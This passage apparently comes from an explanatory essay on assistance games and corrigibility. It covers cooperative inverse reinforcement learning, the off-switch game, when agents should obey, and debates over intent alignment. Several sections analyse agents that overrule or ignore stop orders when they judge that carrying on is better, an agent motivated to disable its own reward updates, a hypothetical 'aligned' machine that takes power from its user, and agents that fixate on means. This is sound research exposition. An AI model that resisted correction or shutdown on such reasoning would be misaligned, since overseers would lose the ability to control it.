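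A principal who plays a CIRL game optimally would never ask for something that lowers her reward by 2, because she knows θ and wants the total to be high. Real people sometimes do. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that shares a human's reward, receives her orders, and decides each time whether to follow them. It proves that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If she isn't, a robot that acts on its best estimate of θ will sometimes disobey, and it will get her more reward than a robot that always obeys.

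Their result assumes that the robot's model of her is correct. Suppose the principal insists on having the bottle without saying whether it is harmful. A common human model treats her as *noisily rational*, meaning that she usually gives the better order but sometimes gives the worse one. A higher value of the parameter β makes her more erratic. If β is 1, her insistence lowers the agent's probability of harm from 0.5 to about 0.14. Fetching is then worth about 0.58, so the agent obeys. If β is 5, the probability falls only to about 0.42. Fetching is then worth about −0.27, so the agent refuses. The two agents care about the same things and hear the same order, but they act differently because they disagree about how erratic she is.

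### A narrow parameter pursued too widely or for too long

The agent that melts down the bicycle has a reward parameter that covers very little, but it can act on anything in the house. Failures of this kind cause damage outside the task, and the agent gives no warning. It has no reason to ask about the bicycle, because no value of θ makes the bicycle matter. A designer can therefore look for things that should make the agent hesitate but never do.

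A narrow parameter can also make an agent disobedient. Milli and colleagues simulated a human whose reward depended on ten features of each action, and gave some robots a model with fewer features. These robots obeyed less than they should have, and some earned less than a robot that obeyed blindly. This happens because a robot treats an order as a mistake if no θ in its model could justify it. In their example, three actions score −1, 0 and +1 on both of two features. No weighting of the features makes the middle action the single best, so the robot will never follow an order to take it, even if the human has an excellent reason that the model omits. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still earned as much as possible in the long run.

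The same paper proposes a way to detect missing features. The robot estimates θ by choosing the value that makes the human's orders most probable. If the model is adequate, an estimate based on a single order should nearly always lead the robot to follow that order. So the robot obeys the first ten orders regardless and checks how often its estimates would have led it to obey. If the rate is well below 100%, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. However, the simulated human was noisily rational, and the paper concedes that people are not.

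A different problem is that the aims a narrow agent learns go out of date. The appointment on Tuesday stops mattering on Wednesday, and people would stop valuing dollars if they could no longer buy things with them. When asked how a narrow agent would find out that an aim had lapsed, Shah answered that by default it would not, and that designers would have to do extra work to make sure it kept doing what people wanted.

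Shah concluded that an AI that acts autonomously for a long time and relies only on narrow value learning must have a feedback mechanism to keep it on track. He compared it with a self-driving car. In principle, one could program a car without sensors to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles by predicting the weather, the friction of every stretch of road and the movements of every other car. In practice, small errors would accumulate and the car would crash, so engineers give it sensors. For an AI, fresh information about what people want plays the role of the sensors. An ambitious learner that settled θ once would be like the car without sensors, because its θ would have to be right for every situation it might meet.

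In the standard CIRL game, θ never changes, so the agent has less reason to ask for such feedback as it becomes more certain about θ, and eventually it doesn't need to ask. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let θ differ from round to round in their repeated game, provided the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. They also prove fundamental limits on learning the best assistance if the preferences can adapt. Fixing the sequence in advance is a serious restriction for a long-lived assistant, because its help often changes what the principal wants next.

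The simplest agent that learns from feedback keeps a running estimate of the reward, updates it with new information, and always maximizes the current estimate. Shah pointed out that such an agent has a reason to disable the updates, because any change would make its future behaviour worse by the current estimate. He thought uncertainty about the reward might help, since an agent that considers several rewards possible can gain from learning more.

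A second difficulty is that people may be unable to judge the situations a very capable AI asks them about. This did not worry Shah much, because an AI whose only remaining questions are too hard for people has probably already learned the easy parts of the reward, and he thought this would probably be enough to prevent an existential catastrophe. He was more worried that people do not know their own goal. The car's engineers know they want it to reach Los Angeles, but a person may still be working out what she wants, and an assistant can influence what she concludes.

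### Means learned as ends

Christiano's narrow learner learns *instrumental* goals on purpose. These are means to something else, while *terminal* goals are ends in themselves. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine what happens when an agent mistakes one for the other. In their opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she would rather have ice cream but eats vegetables for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

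A narrow θ can make the mistake unavoidable. If Θ contains only different weightings of foods, with nothing about health, the assistant can only explain Alice's choice as a taste for vegetables, however carefully it reasons.

The mistake can matter, because an agent that gets credit for each step towards a goal may still never reach it. Marklund's group constructed a counterexample with three states, in which the agent can be pictured as a researcher who lives on grants. In the ordinary state the reward is 0, and at each step the agent can try to move on, succeeding with a small probability ε. It then reaches the means, an application form, where every step gives a reward of −1. From there it can stay as long as it likes or move on to the end, a grant with a large reward M, after which it returns to the ordinary state.

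Let ε be 0.01 and M be 20. An agent that always tries to move on waits 100 steps on average, then spends one step on the form and one on the grant. It earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. This is the best possible average, and in an earlier version of the paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give its general formula as ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε).

Suppose the agent has learned the reward correctly except that it gives the form +1 instead of −1. Under this reward, staying on the form earns 1 per step, while moving on to the grant earns only about 0.21 per step over the whole cycle. So the agent fills in forms forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst any policy can do. The error is small beside the grant's 20, but the grant comes so rarely that a small reward at every step outweighs it. If the average wait were under nineteen steps, an agent with the same error would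 still pursue the grant.

Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result for the three-state example. The *value* of a state is how good it is to be there, counting everything that will follow if the agent acts well from then on. The form has a negative reward but a high value, because it leads to the grant. Suppose the learned reward mixes the true reward with the value. However small the share of value, the agent does as badly as possible if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

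Learning rewards from a person's choices between pairs of clips can produce such a mixture. The standard algorithm assumes that she considers only the rewards within each clip, but she may also consider where each clip ends and what is likely to happen next. If she does, and each clip shows a single step, then with unlimited data the algorithm learns the value of every state, plus a constant, instead of its reward. In the grant example, it would rate the form at about 18.6 and the grant at about 19.8, relative to the ordinary state. The agent would fill in forms forever even if the grant were worth barely more than the 1 it loses at each step on the form.

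The problem arises only when the agent can seldom reach the end but can easily return to a means to it. Marklund and colleagues give an example from an earlier experiment by Ibarz and others, which trained agents on learned rewards in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player climbs a ladder on the way to a key, and the game ends once the level is complete. The trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps asking its patient to resist a compulsion for one minute and never moves on to longer periods, since a cured patient would need no more sessions.

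The evidence for real systems is still limited. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund's group expects its definition of the mixture to be too strict to hold exactly in practice. Some ways of rewarding progress are also safe in principle. The group cites work by Knox and others in which the learned reward measures how good each action is compared with the best one available. This reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, although agents did poorly when they learned it only approximately.

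In a CIRL game, an agent with a correct human model knows that its principal plans ahead, so it can infer that the form is a means to the grant. It gets this wrong if its human model omits her planning or if Θ omits her goal. A designer can test for this error by making the means unnecessary. If a new pill gave Alice all the health benefits of vegetables, an assistant that understood she wanted them for her health would stop serving them.

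Marklund's result also raises a concern about Christiano's defence of narrow learning. An agent can acquire resources as a means again and again, so an agent that mistook acquiring them for an end would never stop. Christiano's answer depends on the principal staying in control of the resources and deciding when to use them.

### A wide parameter that nobody can specify

A designer could avoid these failures by making θ wide enough to include Alice's health, the principal's bicycle and everything else, but such a θ is very hard to specify. The agent needs explicit probabilities over a very large space of possible rewards, and Shah thought somebody would probably build artificial general intelligence before researchers had great techniques for that. This was one reason he did not work on algorithms of this kind. His main reason was that he did not think they offered a solution if general intelligence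 comes from scaled-up deep learning. In that case, training selects a program by how it behaves on the training inputs, and nobody knows how to make sure this program reasons like an assistant.

The human model for a wide θ is just as hard to specify. Suppose an agent had to learn from a person's behaviour how she ranks possible futures for humanity. Under the noisily rational model, she tends to choose whatever leads to the futures she likes best. But if a short computer program would bring about a utopia, writing it would still not be her most likely action. An agent that took the model literally could therefore draw absurd conclusions about how much she values utopia, and modest changes to the model could change those conclusions a lot. Shah replied that a realistic agent would also learn from what people say. The person could tell it that she doesn't want to be enslaved, though it could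 not trust everything she said.

He still thought assistance games might leave little margin for error. If the human model is slightly wrong, the agent may learn a slightly wrong reward, and a powerful agent that maximized it could cause a catastrophe. He was not sure of this, because there is a great deal of evidence that humans do not want to be murdered, and only an unusual error in the model would keep the agent from learning that.

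A badly specified wide parameter is harder to notice than a narrow one used too widely, because the agent may still ask good questions and refuse only things that seem unwise. In the office example, a designer can check whether the agent has learned θ by showing the principal the staples. Designers have no such check for the ranking of distant futures, so when the agent refuses a request, they may be unable to tell whether it knows better or has the wrong θ.

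Milli and colleagues advise designers to include too many features rather than too few, because missing features did lasting harm in their simulations and extra ones, which were random numbers, did not. This advice favours a wide θ, but it assumes that someone can list the features.

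## Ask what the agent is trying to do

Adding features to θ gives the agent more to look after but does not change its motive. An agent that fetches a single bottle for its principal and one that runs her whole life could both be trying to do what she wants, and Christiano would call both aligned. He once described a machine of the second kind, which had only an indirect definition of his long-term values but optimized them effectively. He expected it to take power away from him in the short term so that it could expand faster and keep him safer. He would still call it aligned, though not *corrigible*, which means willing to be corrected, changed or shut down by the people in charge.

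The narrow reading of CIRL is no closer to intent alignment than the ambitious one. A game can have both an ambitious θ and an agent that is trying to help, in which case it models value alignment and intent alignment together. CIRL's definition settles the agent's motive, because the agent's only reward is the principal's reward.

This is stricter than Christiano's definition, which doesn't depend on why the AI is trying. A hired assistant may work hard at what her employer wants purely for the pay, and she counts as aligned under that definition as long as the pay continues. A CIRL agent has no interests of its own that could conflict with the principal's.

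### Apples and oranges

Suppose an assistant thinks his employer likes apples, so he goes to the shop to buy some. In fact she prefers oranges. Is he trying to do what she wants?

Philosophers would distinguish two senses of the question. In the *de re* ("about the thing") sense, the question is whether he is aiming at the particular thing she wants. He isn't, because she wants oranges and he is not trying to buy oranges. In the *de dicto* ("about what is said") sense, the question is whether he is aiming at whatever she wants, under that description. He is, but he is mistaken about which fruit she wants.

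Christiano gave this example and adopted the de dicto sense, under which this assistant is aligned. He thought the de re sense was defensible too, but under it, correcting any of the assistant's beliefs would count as alignment work.

The de dicto assistant will put the apples back as soon as he learns that the person he is shopping for wants oranges, whereas an assistant whose aim was just to buy apples would still buy them.

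Christiano later remarked that people had traditionally used "value alignment" in the de re sense, and he offered "de dicto value alignment" as a name for his own work. Wei Dai thought that using this name consistently would remove most of his worry about misunderstandings. He also thought most people would say that an AI that brings the oranges pursues beneficial goals more "reliably" than one that means well but brings apples. Part of the difference between value alignment and intent alignment is therefore the difference between the de re and de dicto senses, which arises even if θ covers only fruit.

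### What the authors of CIRL meant

The conclusion of the CIRL paper describes a robot that tries to maximize the human's reward without adopting her reward function as its own. This de dicto wanting is how Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoided a robot that wants coffee for itself. Christiano's well-meaning human assistant has the same kind of motive.

The last sentence of the paper points in the other direction. It recommends designing machines that "converge to the right purpose" rather than putting a specific purpose into them. A purpose that converges must change along the way, and it is right when it matches what people really want. On this description, a machine that has not finished learning does not yet have the right purpose, which is the de re sense. The abstract also says that an autonomous system should align its values with those of the humans around it. The two passages are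 consistent if "purpose" in the last sentence means whatever the robot is working towards at the moment, such as ninety staples. The group probably meant this, since the paper also states that the underlying objective is fixed.

Both senses appear in the game, one in the agent's motive and the other in its score. Suppose θ, the fruit the principal wants, is either "apples" or "oranges", and the agent gives apples a probability of 0.7. The right fruit is worth 1 and the wrong fruit 0. The agent buys apples, for an expected reward of 0.7, but if the principal wanted oranges, they both receive 0. The agent's motive was faultless, but the reward depends on which fruit she actually wanted.

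CIRL also has trouble distinguishing the two senses once the agent has finished learning. When the agent is certain that she likes oranges, it might buy them because she wants them, or because it has adopted the aim of keeping her supplied with oranges. Both motives lead to the same actions for the rest of the game. They would lead to different ones if her tastes changed, but θ never changes in CIRL. The promise not to adopt the human's reward function therefore makes a difference only while the agent is still uncertain. This limits CIRL as a formalization of wanting what somebody else wants.

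### Two ways to divide the problem

Shah divided alignment in two ways, which suggest different places to look for a fault. He called the first *definition-optimization*, and ambitious value learning is an attempt at the definition half. He called the second *motivation-competence*, a division that Christiano's definition suggested to him.

Shah preferred the second division for several reasons. People already manage the motivation half, since he could imagine someone sincerely trying to help him, but not someone who could work out the best possible behaviour for his goals. He also thought errors would do less harm. A strong optimizer can turn a slightly wrong definition into a very bad outcome, while he expected that a well-meaning system's incompetence would probably cause small problems. The second division also allows for interaction between the human and the AI, which he thought the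 first could do only awkwardly, if at all.

Shah admitted that the second division was imprecise and that researchers had done little work on it. Many researchers would also argue that any sufficiently intelligent system behaves like an expected utility maximizer and so still has the problems of one. He did not find this argument compelling.

Dai objected that motivation and competence can't be solved separately and then combined. Suppose engineers build a perfect imitation of a person who sincerely wants to help. This solves motivation, but there is no obvious way to add competence. If the imitation can consult a superintelligent question-answering system, it might carelessly ask something that starts the system on a harmful project. Shah called this a failure of competence, since the imitation neither wanted nor foresaw the harm. Dai replied that the combined system was no longer trying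 to do what its principal wanted, which sounds like a failure of motivation.

Christiano answered that the combination is not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such questions. Dai took this to mean that alignment is a property of a system in a particular situation, and asked when anyone could then call the system itself aligned.

CIRL avoids this puzzle because it has a single agent with a single objective, written down in advance. In this respect, its mathematics follows the division between definition and optimization. The designer defines the game, and then a planning algorithm looks for the best policies. The designer can switch to a faster planner without changing the definition, as with the shortcut for the cooking game. Dai saw this independence as the division's great strength.

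But the designer specifies which rewards the principal might have and how each would affect the principal's behaviour, rather than writing down the principal's utility function. The agent has to work out the principal's actual reward. This gives the agent the motive Shah wanted from the motivation half, and the human takes part in the game from the beginning. So CIRL uses the methods of one division of the problem to reach the main aim of the other.

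The two divisions classify the same fault differently. Suppose the agent buys apples because it misunderstands how the principal's choices relate to her tastes. In the motivation-competence division, this is incompetence, which Shah expected to be fairly harmless. In the definition-optimization division, it is an error in the definition, and better optimization will only make the agent pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

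For CIRL, the second description is more accurate. The designer chooses the human model before planning starts, and more computing power does not improve it. A human assistant who keeps buying the wrong fruit may begin to doubt his ideas about his employer, but a CIRL agent can doubt its human model only if the designer gave it more than one to consider. So Shah's optimism about well-meaning systems that make mistakes does not apply to assistance games, even though their agents mean well by construction.

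### An aligned agent in a toy setting

In his later review of Christiano's definition, Shah described CIRL as an aligned agent in a toy setting and called intent alignment something like a generalization of assistance games.

His reason was that the two lead to similar behaviour. An agent in an assistance game assigns a probability to each reward function the human might have, and it gathers information about her so that it can help her better. For the same reason, an AI that is trying to help someone would form beliefs about what she cares about and look for ways to make those beliefs more accurate. Shah hoped researchers could find ways to achieve intent alignment that would encourage all the good behaviour of assistance games without their modelling assumptions, such as the assumption that the human has a fixed reward function and knows what it is.

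Dropping this assumption matters in ordinary life. A person planning a holiday may not know whether she wants mountains or the sea, and she may change her mind after a week of rain. A travel agent can still try to do what she wants by sending brochures or booking rooms she can cancel. Christiano's definition covers this travel agent, but standard CIRL cannot describe him because it requires a θ that the principal knows from the start.

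However, the generalization is much vaguer than the game. Shah thought that CIRL made some progress towards a mathematical definition of safety, but that it shifted the difficulty to providing a well-specified set of possible rewards and a model of how the agent's observations relate to them. He said that intent alignment also shifts the difficulty, in its case to defining "trying", and he did not expect it to lead to a formalization he would be happy with.

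### When the human model is wrong

Dai pressed Christiano on how to distinguish a mistake from a different aim. His test case was *mindcrime*, in which a computer mistreats or deletes minds it has simulated in enough detail to be conscious. Suppose an AI infers what its user wants and generally does well, but never realizes that the user would be horrified by mindcrime. Christiano considered this AI aligned, because it is trying to do what the user wants and has made a moral error. An AI that secretly plots to kill everyone is misaligned, and its secrecy shows that it knows people would object.

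Dai accepted that an AI can make some errors while trying to do what its user wants, but he thought there must be kinds or degrees of error that would make everyone stop describing it that way. Christiano had no formal definition that would identify those errors, and he thought there might be no sharp line between success and failure.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, asked the same question about inverse reinforcement learning. If a system makes inadequate assumptions about human behaviour and infers an entirely wrong reward function, is it mistaken about what the user wants, or is it optimizing something unrelated? She argued that the answer seems to depend on both the algorithm and how an observer interprets it.

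Shah answered that the system as she described it was not intent aligned, though he could see the fuzziness. He agreed that the label depends on an interpretation, but he thought that an interpretation can still provide a lot of evidence about whether a system is safe, and that someone with all the facts could usually classify it. He judged the reward learner more strictly than Christiano judged the man with the apples, possibly because an ordinary IRL system maximizes its estimate as though it were the goal, while the man is still trying to do what his employer wants.

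CIRL removes that difference because its agent always aims at the human's reward. But it does not answer Kosoy's question, as we can see by giving three agents different human models in the office-supplies game.

The principal makes two staples. Her θ is 0.1, so a staple is worth 0.9 to her and a paperclip 0.1. The first agent assumes she makes whichever item she values more. The second assumes she leaves the more valuable item to the agent, which works much faster, and makes the other herself. Both start by treating every θ as equally likely. The third agent starts by treating only values from 0.8 to 1 as possible, and assumes that what she makes doesn't depend on her preferences.

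| Agent's assumption about her behaviour | Average θ after seeing two staples | What it makes | Actual worth to her | What it would make after seeing two paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She makes what she values more | 0.25 | 90 staples | 81 | 90 paperclips |
| She leaves what she values more to the agent | 0.75 | 90 paperclips | 9 | 90 staples |
| Her choice has nothing to do with θ | 0.9 | 90 paperclips | 9 | 90 paperclips |

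All three agents have the same objective and use the same formula. The first two also expect the same reward, 67.5, from different choices. The second agent's assumption is plausible, since some people do divide work this way, and the agent would serve them well. Most observers would say it is trying to help her but has misread her.

The third agent is harder to describe so kindly. In the office game, it makes ninety paperclips whatever she does, just as a machine that cared only about paperclips would. On Filan's podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano's stereotypical example of misalignment was an AI that might want a lot of paperclips in the long run while humanity wants to flourish. Yet the third agent's written objective is to maximize the human's reward.

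Kosoy made this point more generally. An agent's beliefs could include a symbol for the "true reward", defined as whatever the user truly wants. If the agent maximizes this quantity, one can call it intent aligned and excuse anything bad it does as an innocent mistake. But unless the designer builds specific assumptions about the true reward into the agent's prior, she said, "such an agent can be anything at all".

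In CIRL as defined, the agent cannot make this kind of mistake, because the game draws θ from the same prior that the agent uses, and in the optimal pair of policies the agent knows the rule that the human follows. The agent may not know θ, but it can hold a false theory of the person only when a designer puts it in front of a real principal who doesn't match the game. CIRL then doesn't distinguish an agent that is wrong about her from one that is pursuing something else.

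An experiment in the CIRL paper shows how gradual the change can be. In its grid world, a parameter λ sets how close to optimal the robot expects the human's behaviour to be. (β in the bottle example runs the other way, with higher values meaning a more erratic human.) When λ is 0, the robot treats her actions as unrelated to her preferences, as the third office agent does. When λ is infinite, it expects her to act optimally. The experiment measured *regret*, which is how much less reward the robot earned than it would have if it had known θ.

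Regret was lowest at intermediate values of λ. If λ is too low, the robot learns nothing from watching the human. If it is too high, the robot expects many different preferences to lead to the same path, so the human's path cannot show it which preferences she has. Regret measures how well the robot helps, but no value of λ marks a point where the robot stops trying to help.

In another of Kosoy's examples, an agent considers an irreversible action. While discussing it, Shah proposed a way to tell a mistake from a different aim. If the agent can predict that its user would say no and goes ahead anyway, it would be hard to argue that it is intent aligned. This test resembles Christiano's point about the secret plot, and it works well for an agent that understands people.

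Kosoy replied that the agent might be unable to make the prediction. In her example, the agent suspects that it is in a simulation run by a hostile superintelligence, and the simulated user would approve of the action. Shah agreed that this could happen in theory, but he thought it would be quite surprising, especially in a system trained to accept correction.

The third office agent evades Shah's test in a simpler way. If it treats the principal's words as mere objects, like her staples, it learns nothing about what she wants when she shouts "no paperclips", so it never defies a wish it knows about. The test therefore depends on the quality of the agent's human model, which was already in doubt.

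A designer can instead ask whether the agent would have acted differently if the principal had wanted something else. This test separates the third agent from the other two, as the last column of the table shows. It does not separate the first agent from the second, which responds to her wishes but gets them backwards. Still, it is reasonable to require at least that an agent's behaviour depend on her preferences before saying that it aims at them, whatever its stated objective.

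Kosoy granted that intent alignment works if the designer chooses the right prior, but she objected that the assumptions about the prior are then "doing all the work". Shah answered that the same was true of Kosoy's own approach, which looks for mathematical guarantees under explicit assumptions about the world. Both points apply to CIRL. The line that gives the agent its motive is the easiest part of the definition to write, but it makes the agent helpful only if the prior and the human model are good enough.

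### Where the goal comes from

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a related problem in an exchange with Shah. He read most or all of the CIRL papers as describing a generic goal-seeking system whose goal happens to be "the human gets what they want". He asked how anyone could make sure that an AI had this goal rather than a substitute that would diverge from it in unfamiliar situations.

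Shah thought this was a reasonable criticism, and he connected it to Russell's principle that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. The goal the system learns depends on how it infers preferences from behaviour. If this inference is inaccurate, which he thought quite likely, the system will learn a different goal, and the result could be catastrophic.

In this reply, Shah described an agent with a wrong human model as having a different goal. In the CIRL paper's terms, the same agent has the right goal and false beliefs. Both descriptions imply the same actions, but Shah's is a better warning to a designer who thinks the choice of objective has already made the system safe.

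Shah's answer also covers only part of Byrnes's question. Even with a perfect human model, somebody has to build a machine that uses the objective in the definition, and CIRL does not address whether training would give a neural network that objective. A participant in the discussion of Christiano's definition observed that most people at MIRI seemed to think the main difficulty was getting from an explicit goal to a system that is actually trying to achieve it.

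Shah had contrasted two ways of building a safe AI. In the first, engineers build a system that can maximize any function and then try to give it the right one. In the second, they make the good properties part of how the system reasons. Byrnes responded by putting CIRL in the first group, as a goal-seeker with a good goal.

Shah placed the CIRL agent somewhere between agents that maximize a known, definite utility function, which are clearly goal-directed, and systems that maximize no simple function, which are not. The CIRL agent is uncertain about its utility function and gets information about it from humans, so a goal drives its actions, but the goal comes from somebody else. Shah thought imitation learning was unclear for the same reason.

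Byrnes compared two machines. One has the goal that its overseer achieves her goals, so it studies what food she likes and how she responds to new experiences. The other has the goal of making a racing car as fast as possible, so it studies how the engine responds to different fuels and how the tyres respond to the weather. He did not see a fundamental difference between them. Both have a fixed goal and investigate what they don't know about achieving it. An agent's questions are therefore poor evidence that it is trying to help, since a machine with almost any goal will investigate what it needs to know to achieve that goal.

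He did see a very important practical difference, in that the first goal does not seem to give the machine troublesome subgoals, and Shah basically agreed. But that advantage depends on the real overseer's behavior shaping the machine's picture of the overseer. The office agent that ignores what its principal does has the same written goal as the helpful machine, and it would pursue paperclips as single-mindedly as the other machine pursues speed.

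## Ask what the agent does when told to stop

Suppose the office agent has started on its ninety staples and the principal tells it to stop. If its reward is whatever she wants at the moment, it stops, because she has just said what she wants. If its reward is everything she values over her whole life, the order is only evidence about that reward, and the agent stops if it then expects stopping to serve her better than carrying on. It will usually stop, since people usually have good reasons for telling it to, but it could decide that carrying on serves her better and disobey.

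A small θ does not by itself produce the first kind of agent. No θ in the office game makes stopping best, so a designer who wants a narrow agent to stop has to include a θ for which the principal wants nothing more done.

An agent that reliably stops when told to is corrigible, but by default rational agents have reasons to resist being shut down. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible system to an employee who ignores criticism and can use legal technicalities and manipulation to avoid being fired.

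The definition of intent alignment does not require an agent to stop when told. Christiano's hypothetical machine that took power from him for his own good was aligned, because it was trying to do what he wanted. One can still argue that an intent-aligned agent would stop in practice, because people want to stay in control of their machines and this is one of the easier things to learn about them. An agent trying to do what they want would therefore try to keep them in control. Christiano thought it plausible that narrow value learning could teach this well enough.

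However, an order to stop may not reflect what the person wants. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should hand over control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow but shouldn't let a child switch on manual mode by accident. If alignment required obeying every such command, a car that protected the child would be misaligned. But people most need an off switch when they have made a mistake in building the machine. If the mistake is in its motive or its model of them, they can't rely on its judgement about whether they really want it to stop.

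### Act, wait or switch off

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this question as a small assistance game. The agent is considering one action. The human knows what the action is worth to her, but the agent has only a probability distribution over its value. The agent can act at once without giving her a chance to intervene, for example by disabling the off switch. It can tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

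Suppose the human is rational, so she allows the action exactly when it is worth at least 0 to her. Then waiting is never worse than the agent's other two options, and it is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could be good or bad. She switches the agent off only when the action would be bad for her, so an agent that wants what is good for her has no reason to mind. The same reasoning applies to an agent that is very confident in its plan. The group compared this to the decision theory theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

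Real people make mistakes, and a simple version of the game shows how much this matters. Let the action be worth +10 with probability q and −10 otherwise, and let the human judge it correctly with probability p. Acting at once earns, on average,

10q − 10(1 − q) = 10(2q − 1).

If the agent waits, it gains 10 when the action is good and she allows it, and loses 10 when the action is bad and she allows it by mistake. Waiting therefore earns

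10pq − 10(1 − p)(1 − q) = 10(p + q − 1).

If q is above one half, the agent does better by waiting only if p is greater than q, and at p = q it is indifferent. So it waits for her verdict only if it considers her at least as good a judge of this action as it is. (If q is below one half, its best alternative is to switch itself off, and it waits if p is above 1 − q.)

| | q = 0.6 | q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
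| Act at once | 2 | 9 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a human who is always right | 6 | 9.5 |
| Wait for a human who is right nine times in ten | 5 | 8.5 |
| Wait for a human who is right 55 times in 100 | 1.5 | 5 |

At q = 0.6, the agent gains 3 by waiting for someone who is right nine times in ten. At q = 0.95, it would lose 0.5 by waiting for the same person, so it acts. Its choice changes because it has become more confident, as it should when it learns about her, and not because her judgment has got worse.

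This second agent could also ignore a spoken order to stop. In 1,000 cases where q is 0.95, the action is good in 950, and she mistakenly says stop in 95 of those. It is bad in the other 50, and she rightly says stop in 45. About 68 per cent of her stops are mistakes, so an agent that listened and then did what it thought best would carry on. At q = 0.6, only 14 per cent of her stops would be mistakes, and the agent would obey.

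The human has to be responding to the action for any of this to work. If the switch went off at random, as though lightning had struck it, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options. Hadfield-Menell's group gave a formula for the case in which the agent's belief about the action's worth is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting, Δ, is

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

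Here E[π′] is the average rate at which her probability of allowing the action increases with its worth, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is what the agent gains because her decision isn't random, and the second is what it would lose if her decision were random. The gain shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of the action's worth, so an agent that knows exactly what the action is worth has a reason to wait only if she is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) uses a different model of human error and also finds that waiting is never the best choice for an agent with no uncertainty when the human is boundedly rational.

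A designer might respond by making the agent more uncertain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that the agent became more willing to wait but less useful. It was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

### Obedience has a price

The agent makes one decision in the off-switch game, but Milli's group studied an agent that learns from a long series of orders. They measured its *obedience*, the probability that it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage*, the extra reward it earns compared with an agent that always obeys.

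In the simulations, the human chose among ten actions, with some errors. As the agent learned her preferences, its advantage grew and its obedience fell, until it followed her orders only when she chose the best action. The more erratic she was, the more the agent eventually gained by overruling her, although it took longer to learn enough to do so. So the agent becomes hardest to command for the people who make the most mistakes, which is good for them if its model of them is correct.

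Milli and colleagues did not trust the model to be correct, so they looked for approximations that would fail by obeying too much. One agent ignores its prior and picks the θ that makes the human's orders so far most probable. They proved that if any agent of this general type would follow the human's first order, this one would too. A wrong estimate of how erratic the human is doesn't affect its choice of action, because the error multiplies every weight in its estimate of θ by the same factor and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The theoretically optimal agent lacks this protection. Milli and colleagues concluded that designers should eventually build agents that decide intelligently when to obey, but that until then their agents should err on the side of obedience.

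### When the message doesn't get through

Even when the human in these games is right, she may fail to stop the agent because it mishears or misreads her. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) illustrates this with an example adapted from Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. He believes the booking is worth something between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If he asks first, Alice approves nine times in ten, and the booking is then worth 45 on average. Rob therefore asks, because asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

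Suppose there is a small probability ε that the answer Rob gets is the opposite of what Alice prefers, perhaps because the line is bad, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. Asking is now worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than 40 once ε is above about 1.2 per cent, so Rob then books without asking. For asking to be worthwhile, Alice's answers have to be far more reliable here than in the game with ±10, because a mistaken "no" loses 45 on average and a correct "no" saves only 5.

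Neth uses the example to separate learning from deferring, which the comparison with free information conflated. At ε = 0.02, deferring is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing Alice's answer and then choosing freely is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book whatever she said. An agent can therefore value information about its principal as the theorem requires and still ignore her.

He also doubts that agents will always value information. The theorem assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst case, and an agent that follows one may prefer to go without information because evidence can mislead. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a real agent will approximate it, and a sensible one will know that it does.

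The principal and the agent may also each know things the other doesn't. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a principal wants some files deleted. Her computer is equally likely to run operating system version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The agent has code written for one of the two versions, and only the agent knows which. Working code is worth 3 on the old version and 5 on the new one, but modern code crashes the old version, for a payoff of −5. If the agent always asks, a principal with the old version faces even odds of +3 and −5, so she rationally says no, even when the agent has code that would have worked. Under the best joint plan, the agent sometimes acts without asking. An agent that doesn't ask may therefore be neither overconfident nor badly motivated, though its principal would have trouble telling.

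A correction can also fail because the agent doesn't recognize it as one. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes a limit on what an agent can infer if it assumes that the human acts as though she were alone. If her best action for one goal is also a best action for another, seeing it can never make the agent certain which goal she has. Suppose a car assigns a probability of 0.9 to its passenger wanting to go to the office and 0.1 to her wanting to go to the clinic, and both routes begin on the same road. The passenger, who wants the clinic, seizes the wheel and steers onto that road. She thinks she has corrected the car, but it still assigns 0.9 to the office.

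### Carey's faulty agents

All the agents so far have had the right reward function and lacked only the value of θ. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked what happens if a programmer has made an error in the function itself. In his example, a safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and the two values of θ are equally likely. The human knows θ and tells the agent what to do. There is a 10 per cent chance that somebody has flipped a sign in the agent's code, so that it scores the risky action at 54 instead of −50 when θ is 1.

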